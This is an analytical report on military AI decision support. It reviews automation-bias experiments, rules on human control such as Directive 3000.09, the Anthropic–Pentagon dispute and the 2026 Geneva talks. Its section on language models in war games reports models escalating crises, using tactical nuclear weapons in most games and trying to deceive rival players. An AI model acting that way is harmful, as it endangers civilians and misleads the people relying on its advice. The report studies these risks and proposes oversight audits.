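These figures count switches to the right answer as well as the wrong one, and accepting a correction is not a bias. Most participants also had little ability to tell the planes apart on their own. In the practice rounds, with no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 out of five right, hardly better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to almost anyone.

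### What the West Point figures mean

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, this time separating good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could check the plane against a guide.

The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the public in 9.0 percent. But the AI was right in roughly half of those trials, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. A regression in the same paper covers only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. It gives rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. These higher figures would be more useful to a commander, because they measure how often people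 go along with a machine that is wrong.

The paper's counts show the same thing if half of the advice was correct, as random assignment should roughly ensure.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of the half with wrong advice | About 8% | About 18% |
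| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of the half with correct advice | About 89% | About 90% |

Kahn and colleagues probably overcounted how often participants rejected correct advice. They call the 229 and 718 cases "algorithm aversion" and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. But they defined following advice as switching to match it. When a cadet already had the right answer and the AI agreed, they seem to have counted the unchanged answer as a rejection.

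According to the paper, the analysis kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but this does not match the 516 trials analyzed. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of those rounds, there should be about 519 trials with advice, including those without a contradiction.

So the 45 percent is not a rate of algorithm aversion. A better estimate would count only the times when correct advice contradicted someone. Cadets identified 77 percent of planes correctly during practice. If they did as well in the timed rounds, correct advice contradicted them about 59 times, and they accepted it about 29 times, or half. The public identified 52 percent correctly during practice. On the same assumption, correct advice contradicted them about 382 times, and they accepted it about 78 times, or a fifth.

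This estimate is uncertain, because the time limit probably lowered accuracy and a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would change the result a lot. But it suggests that the cadets may have been better than the public at using good advice, where the paper finds no difference, as well as at resisting bad advice. The coding problem does not affect the finding about bad advice, since people can switch to a wrong answer only if the advice contradicted a right one.

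Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets did better because of their training but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common, and they knew more about AI and were more skeptical of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while among the public agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in training, but the description made almost no difference to the matched public. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, so the volunteers may not be typical even of West Point.

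### A robot that disagrees at random

People gave in far more often in an experiment on simulated drone strikes. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people in a laboratory at a university and 423 online. None of them had to have military experience. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could mean the death of children, and then ran 12 trials in these steps:

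1. Eight grey images flashed past for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one.
2. One of the images reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which it had carried.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed, at random.
4. The participant answered again, and then fired a missile or withdrew.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. They changed the decision about whether to kill at similar rates. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 percent for first answers to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent.

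The robot's appearance mattered little. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure on a screen. Online, the talking humanoid changed people's minds 67.9 percent of the time, and a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box changed them 65.1 percent of the time. This matters because military software looks much more like the text box.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are strongly disposed to trust unreliable AI. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and they argue that participants might have inferred from its frequent disagreement that it was faulty. But that would have been hard to infer, because nobody told participants whether they had been right. A robot that was correct 90 percent of the time would have disagreed with the laboratory group in about four of the 12 trials. This one disagreed in six, a difference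 few people would notice.

Whether it makes sense to give in depends on how reliable each side is. If a person is right with probability *p* and an adviser with probability *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated, then when they disagree the chance that the adviser is right is

(1 − *p*)*q* / [(1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)]

| Person's chance of being right | Adviser's chance of being right | Chance the adviser is right when they disagree |
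|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 45% |
| 55% | 70% | 66% |
| 77% | 70% | 41% |
| 95% | 70% | 11% |
| 95% | 99% | 84% |

A participant who thought their own judgment was barely better than a coin toss, and assumed the robot was right 70 percent of the time, was reasonable to switch to the robot's answer. The mistake was assuming the robot was accurate. In a real headquarters, officers get that assumption from what the software's testers tell them, so training officers to be more skeptical addresses only part of the problem.

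The bottom row shows why a very good machine is hard to supervise. Even an officer who is right 95 percent of the time will usually be wrong when the two disagree. But the officer is right in about one in six disagreements, and an officer who always defers to the machine will make the wrong decision in all of those cases.

The formula also treats both mistakes as equally bad. An officer might reasonably refuse to bomb a house even when the adviser is probably right, because killing a family is worse than letting a launcher escape. Holbrook's participants seem to have felt similarly, since they were less likely to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies.

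### Soldiers who discount the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested soldiers on a task closer to real targeting. For the paper, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa built a replica of a military's decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan for some participants to assess intelligence from AI and others to assess intelligence from human analysts.

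Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from intelligence officers, and the difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky says he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, and he criticizes legal scholars for assuming that commanders will approve whatever the software recommends.

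The study is strong evidence that the label "AI" does not automatically make soldiers more willing to strike. It is weaker evidence on whether they would catch a bad recommendation, because it compares the machine with human officers, and people might approve too many strikes on the advice of either. In the first weeks of the Gaza war, for example, an officer who trusted Lavender less than he trusted a colleague could still have approved nearly everything on its list.

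The researchers also tested "explainable AI" features, which reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the paper's abstract (reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the two groups. The abstract's wording is safer, because a gap can become too small to detect without disappearing.

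A smaller gap is welcome only if the machine's advice is good; otherwise, the explanation has helped persuade people to accept a bad strike. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. A test of whether explanations improve judgment would include faulty recommendations whose explanations reveal the fault, such as reliance on an eight-year-old photograph, and would count how many people noticed.

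Some of the reluctance may come from doubts about the machine's morals more than its accuracy. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants received advice from a robot or a person. Those advised by the robot often doubted that it understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following it blindly, but this is weak evidence that none did, because people who defer to a machine may not realize it or want to admit it.

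The Australian Army paid for a study in which the machine's advice seemed to make no difference. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (2024), Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to protect a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot by clicking a mouse. In some clips a stranger aimed a rifle at the patrol, and in others the stranger held only a camera or phone. The rules allowed the cadets to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

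Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets made the right choice. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyes. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer account of the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. It also says that some of the worry about such software is premature.

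The cadets often misjudged what they saw, which makes the figures less reassuring than that suggests. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that in the clearer version of one set of clips, cadets chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but about 29 percent when the stranger had a camera, so they shot most of the people with cameras. A correct label on the camera ought to have prevented some of those shootings. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one.

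### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What they had to go on | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | A picture, for 7 or 10 seconds | Switched in 23% of rounds with advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | The easier pictures from the same test | Followed wrong AI advice 8.3% and 18.2% of the time |
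| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 people in two experiments | Their memory of an image shown for 0.65 seconds | Changed their identification in 58.3% and 67.3% of disagreements |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Intelligence on a replica of a targeting system | Less willing to approve strikes on AI advice than on officers' advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian officer cadets | A 20-second video | No detectable effect |

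The clearest pattern is that people relied on the machine most when they had the least information. Holbrook's participants, who could not look at the symbol again however long they thought about it, relied on the machine more than the Australians, who could watch the stranger's hands. Within a single experiment, Horowitz and Kahn also found that people switched more often when a feature was hidden and they had less time. Giving an officer another minute may therefore help little unless there is something new to look at.

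The stakes also seem to matter, mainly when following the machine would mean killing civilians. The Israeli soldiers gave the system's advice the least weight when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. But high stakes do not always reduce deference, since Holbrook's participants deferred to the machine more than those in any other experiment, despite the warning about children. No one died in any of these experiments, and in combat a soldier who fears for his own unit may be more inclined to shoot.

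Training could plausibly explain the West Point cadets' results, but it doesn't work equally well everywhere. Almost half of the Australians had taken a university course in military ethics, and they still seem to have shot many people who were holding cameras. A course on the limits of AI can teach people to doubt a label without making them better at telling a camera from a rifle.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the Australians may have ignored the labels because the instructions said the labels could be wrong. That is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Holbrook's robot also said it could make mistakes, and people followed it anyway. Whether people see the machine err probably matters more. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reviews experiments in which participants learn the true answer after each decision, such as whether an item from a production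 line was faulty. These participants trust an accurate machine more than an inaccurate one.

Officers who approve strikes seldom get such quick feedback. They may not learn that a target was wrong until weeks later, if ever. Software with a good record can also make them less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

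### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies followed people through months of using the same system. The West Point cadets each saw four or five wrong recommendations, in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. If a headquarters system were wrong once in 200 recommendations and an officer reviewed 60 a day, the officer would see a wrong one about every three days, after about 200 correct ones. An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong cannot show how alert that officer would be.

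In the aircraft and robot experiments, people also had to give their own answer before they heard the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues recommend a period of deliberation before the advice arrives, which might reduce overtrust. But targeting software like Maven or Lavender shows a candidate target to an officer who has not yet formed a view, so the officer may be more inclined to accept it than the people in these experiments were. A military could copy the experiments by hiding the software's score until an analyst had written down a judgment, but this would slow down targeting, and most armies buy the software to save time.

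The studies also tested people one at a time, without a commander waiting for an answer. A quota, or pressure for more targets like that reported in Gaza, could overcome a soldier's distrust of a machine. Kahn and colleagues note that standing orders could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, and that senior officers would then be at fault. They also say their test could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Officials described that kind of error after the strike on the school in Minab.

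### Language models in war games

Language models can advise on much larger decisions, such as whether to retaliate for an attack. Researchers have mostly studied this by having the models play war games themselves.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same language model each run an invented country for 14 turns. On each turn, the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some built up arms in response to each other. Nuclear attacks were rare. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

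That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been any calmer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts who played in teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on much of the overall approach, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and with how the researchers set up the discussion. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. A military staff that used a model to rehearse an enemy's reaction could therefore get much the same answer for very different enemies.

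Newer models reason better but have not been reliably more restrained. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and described the results in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. The models tried to deceive each other and anticipate each other's moves, but none ever chose to give way, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games with no set end and much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

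The result about deadlines suggests that a change in the rules can turn a cautious player into an aggressive one. The 95 percent figure therefore describes these models in this game, and a different scenario might produce a very different number. The models had no population to lose and may have treated the crisis as fiction. People also sometimes use nuclear weapons in war games when they might never do so in reality.

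These games are better evidence against putting a language model in charge than about using one as an adviser. A president could reject a model's case for a nuclear strike. But a staff officer with an hour to prepare four options might copy three of them from the model, leaving the president to choose from a list that leaned toward force. To measure that influence, researchers would have to give a model's advice to only some human players and see whether they fought sooner than the rest.

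## 2012 to 2026: rules on human control and the gap over decision support

The main American rule on automated killing, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, covers weapons but not advice, so it would not apply to a president choosing from options that a language model helped to write. Talks in Geneva on an international agreement have much the same limit.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive is meant to make unintended attacks less likely. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the causes it addresses include coding errors, lost communications, enemy hacking and misunderstandings between operator and machine.

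The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is flexible, and a person does not have to approve each attack or be able to steer the weapon. A commander who decides where, when, how and why to use it may have exercised enough judgment. The directive could therefore permit a weapon that circles for two hours and attacks any launcher it finds.

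An armed service that wants such a weapon needs approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

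- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, such as a homing missile.
- Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast for people to handle, if an operator supervises them.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, which the Pentagon added in 2023.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

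These weapons must still meet the directive's standards for testing and training. The exemption for defensive systems would cover a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode, even though Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The directive does not apply at all to mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons.

Michael Horowitz, who later tested how people respond to machine advice, ran the Pentagon office that oversaw the directive's 2023 revision. He told Breaking Defense that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

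### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and for "controllable" systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and a person on the loop could do both without approving any attack.

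The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of Washington Post reporting. No announcement appears to have followed, so the 2023 text was probably still in force in November. In Congress, a Senate panel approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. A House committee told the Pentagon to update the directive but left the department more discretion. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the Senate rules' path through Congress uncertain.

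In April, the Pentagon approved but did not announce a revision of its targeting doctrine, the guide to how American forces choose what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, covers the revision. A new chapter describes an expected shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that fast wars may require complete autonomy. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

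A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That may accurately describe current practice, since the chapter is about the future. Outsiders cannot check how far the doctrine goes, because the only public version dates from 2018.

### A program that ranks targets

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give an example of what the directive leaves out. A program at a headquarters combines intercepted calls, satellite pictures of hidden vehicles, and posts by villagers about military traffic. It ranks possible targets and gives each one a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a high-priority target and asks for ways to attack it.

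A report then comes in that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The program returns one, shows that the available bomb has a larger blast radius, and revises its civilian estimate. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target will escape against the added danger to civilians. Suppose the commander then approves the strike.

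The program needs no senior review, although it ranked the site, proposed the bomb, and supplied the estimate that the commander relied on. Under the directive, the program is not a weapon because it cannot fire anything, and the bomb is not an autonomous weapon because people selected its target.

| | Drone that selects the site and attacks it | Program that ranks the site for an officer |
|---|---|---|
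| Senior review under the directive | Yes, unless exempt or waived | No |
| The directive's testing standards | Yes | No |
| A person approves this attack | Not necessarily | Yes |
| The law of armed conflict governs the attack | Yes | Yes |

The boundary also depends on where the software runs. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find possible targets and point them out to an operator. Software that does this inside a missile launcher must meet the testing standards, but the same code on a headquarters server does not.

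The Pentagon's general principles for AI apply to decision-support software, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention a standard assessment of AI models that a Pentagon team is developing under a law passed by Congress. But nobody has to scrutinize a program that proposes hundreds of targets a day as closely as they would a single new autonomous drone.

### Whether to treat advice like a weapon

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support. They propose that a named person answer for each attack that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations, that operators carefully review every such target at each stage, and that the software keep readable records of its reasoning. Lawyers would also have to review the software as a "means or method of warfare". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon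 system.

The record of reasoning would help investigators after a strike like the one on the school in Minab, but a language model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer. The paper acknowledges this problem and calls for "faithful" records, which are still partly a research goal. Careful review at every stage would also conflict with the Army's hope of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

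One can reasonably argue that software that only advises commanders should not need the same review as a weapon. Almost everything in a headquarters informs attacks, including weather forecasts and road maps, and senior officials could not review it all. Engineers may update targeting software every week, far more often than a missile's design changes. Delay can also lead to deaths. If the Pentagon had to approve software that compares old target files with recent satellite pictures, that software might arrive too late to prevent a strike on a school. A commander also still approves the strike, so existing law already applies to the decision.

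A narrower rule would meet most of these objections. It could cover only software that proposes a person or place to attack or estimates civilian harm, which would include Maven's ranked list but exempt weather forecasts. It could require a new review only when an update changes how the software performs these tasks. The Pentagon could adopt this rule alone, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky's proposal for a stricter limit on civilian harm would need agreement among states. The argument that a commander still approves the strike is less convincing, because it assumes that the commander could notice an error in the software's output.

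### A limit set by a supplier

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a company could set its own rules for military use of its AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that would require AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using, refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

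Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not rule out the weapons forever, and offered to help make the technology more reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

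Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was stricter than the government's "any lawful use" standard, which excludes little here because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass review. Even if neither side wanted Claude to control such a weapon, Anthropic's limit meant that the Pentagon would have had to ask the company's permission if it changed its mind.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage, and the company sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither of these early rulings settled who should decide how the military uses AI.

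The Pentagon has a strong argument about accountability, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. An army also cannot depend on a tool that its maker might switch off during a war. Anthropic's best argument is about safety, because a manufacturer that knows its product is unreliable for some purpose has good reason to refuse to sell it for that purpose. The directive also requires reliability. Human Rights Watch called the decision a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The dispute does not support so strong a conclusion, because the Pentagon rejected a supplier's limit without repealing the directive.

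The June memorandum supported the Pentagon's position. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, secretly modify or prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes it as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is slightly narrower, because it applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated" conduct inconsistent with its policies and allows temporary waivers.

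Anthropic's limits did not cover Claude's work with Maven during the war with Iran. Both the company's limits and the Pentagon's directive restricted weapons that act without a person, but placed few restrictions on software that advises people.

### The Geneva talks

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 members can block a decision.

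In September 2026 the members agreed on a text that could serve as the basis for new rules. The United States and Russia had pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day, according to Adevărul. The members dropped provisions that the weapons must work predictably, that states must consider ethics, and that a person must check targets identified by AI before an attack. The Politis report *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»* adds that the final text still recognizes that human control and judgment are necessary to comply with humanitarian law. The text also restricts weapons that cannot comply.

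The review conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on 20 November, but ran into the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Khaama Press reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules.

The United States preferred something closer to guidelines, arguing that humanitarian law already provides a framework. A senior diplomat told Reuters in September that the American position had hardened over the previous six months (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day in November and later rejected the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

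The conference agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. A group of government experts will do the work and recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding agreement was "still open". According to Anews, the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

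The mandate commits governments to a process but not to a treaty, and the countries that blocked negotiations in 2026 can block a binding text in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside this process, as governments did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which neither the United States nor Russia has joined. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to do this. Such a treaty could put pressure on armies outside it, but it would not bind the ones that use the weapons most.

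Decision-support systems such as Gospel, Lavender and Maven almost certainly fall outside the mandate, which concerns lethal autonomous weapons, because they give their recommendations to a person. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* explains the Red Cross view that using AI only to analyze intelligence does not necessarily make a weapon autonomous. It also describes a weapon close to the kind the talks are about, a Russian drone that struck a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. Investigators for The New York Times found that operators had directed the drone toward the station and that software on board appeared to have picked out the propane tanks.

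In September, states dropped the provision that came closest to covering such software, which dealt with checking targets that AI has identified. The experts could bring it back because the instrument's content is not yet settled, but the United States and Russia have rejected the provision once.

Public opinion may add little pressure to regulate decision support. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, but people distinguished much less between the other uses. People who saw AI as beneficial were more supportive of its military use, and so were people who saw it as risky, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind. The survey took place in January 2026,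 before the strike on the school in Minab, and opinions may have changed since.

### Three tests of human control

Jungherr and colleagues argue that a person formally "in the loop" may still lack control, because control also requires them to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, be able to step in, and answer for the result. Sparrow's responsibility gap concerns how anyone can fairly answer for a machine's choice. An auditor can more easily check the practical conditions by asking whether the officer had time to review the target, access to the evidence, and real power to refuse.

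| Test | What an auditor could check | How a headquarters could pass without real control |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review | How long the officer had each file open before deciding | Officers leave files open without reading them |
| Access to the evidence | Which original images and records the officer opened, and how old they were | Officers open the evidence but cannot interpret it |
| Power to refuse | What officers refused, and what happened to the target and to them afterwards | Officers refuse a few easy cases to keep up appearances |

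Time is the easiest to measure because software can log it automatically, but an average can hide rushed approvals. An officer who handles 60 files in ten hours averages ten minutes each, but might have approved 40 of them in 30 seconds apiece and spent 29 minutes on each of the other 20. An auditor should therefore publish the share of decisions that took less than a set minimum. Trials with faulty files could set that minimum by showing how long officers need to find the faults.

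Checking an officer's access to the evidence is a better test of a decision's quality than measuring the time spent on it, because extra time doesn't correct an outdated file like the one on Minab. For a sample of approved targets, an auditor could check whether the officer opened a recent photograph and whether two supposedly independent reports came from the same source. A second team could then assess the same targets from the original data without seeing the software's score.

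An auditor could also plant faulty files among the real ones, with a safeguard to make sure that no approval reaches a weapon. Such a file might contain an eight-year-old photograph or a phone that now belongs to the suspect's brother. It takes many of these to prove that reviewers are good. If reviewers miss one faulty file in 100, the chance that they catch every one of *n* planted files is

0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

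Reviewers who miss one planted file in 100 would still have a 74 percent chance of catching all 30 in a test of that size, so a perfect result proves little. With 300 planted files the chance is about 5 percent, so a perfect result would be good evidence that reviewers miss fewer than one in 100. A headquarters that handles 60 real targets a day could plant three files a day and reach 300 in a little over three months.

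The power to refuse is the hardest to audit, because a low refusal rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody dares to refuse. Suppose 5 percent of a program's recommendations are wrong, and two headquarters each refuse five files out of 100. One refuses the five bad files, while the other refuses five at random and has only about a one-in-four chance of catching even one bad file. Their refusal rates are identical, so auditors could tell them apart only by planting files known to be wrong or by reviewing the decisions later.

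The auditor would also need to know whether anything discourages officers from refusing targets. If an officer has to write a page to reject a target but can approve one with a click, the paperwork encourages approval. So does a commander who demands more targets, as one Israeli officer said his superiors did. An auditor could compare the paperwork for approving and refusing, interview officers in confidence, check whether refused targets returned without new evidence, and see whether officers who refused often lost their posts. In an on-the-loop system, the auditor would also have to test whether a person can stop the attack in time.

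Armies have good reasons to keep individual target files secret, but they could let cleared inspectors read the logs and publish only the totals. The Pentagon could put these checks into the directive without deciding whether a program like Maven is a weapon.
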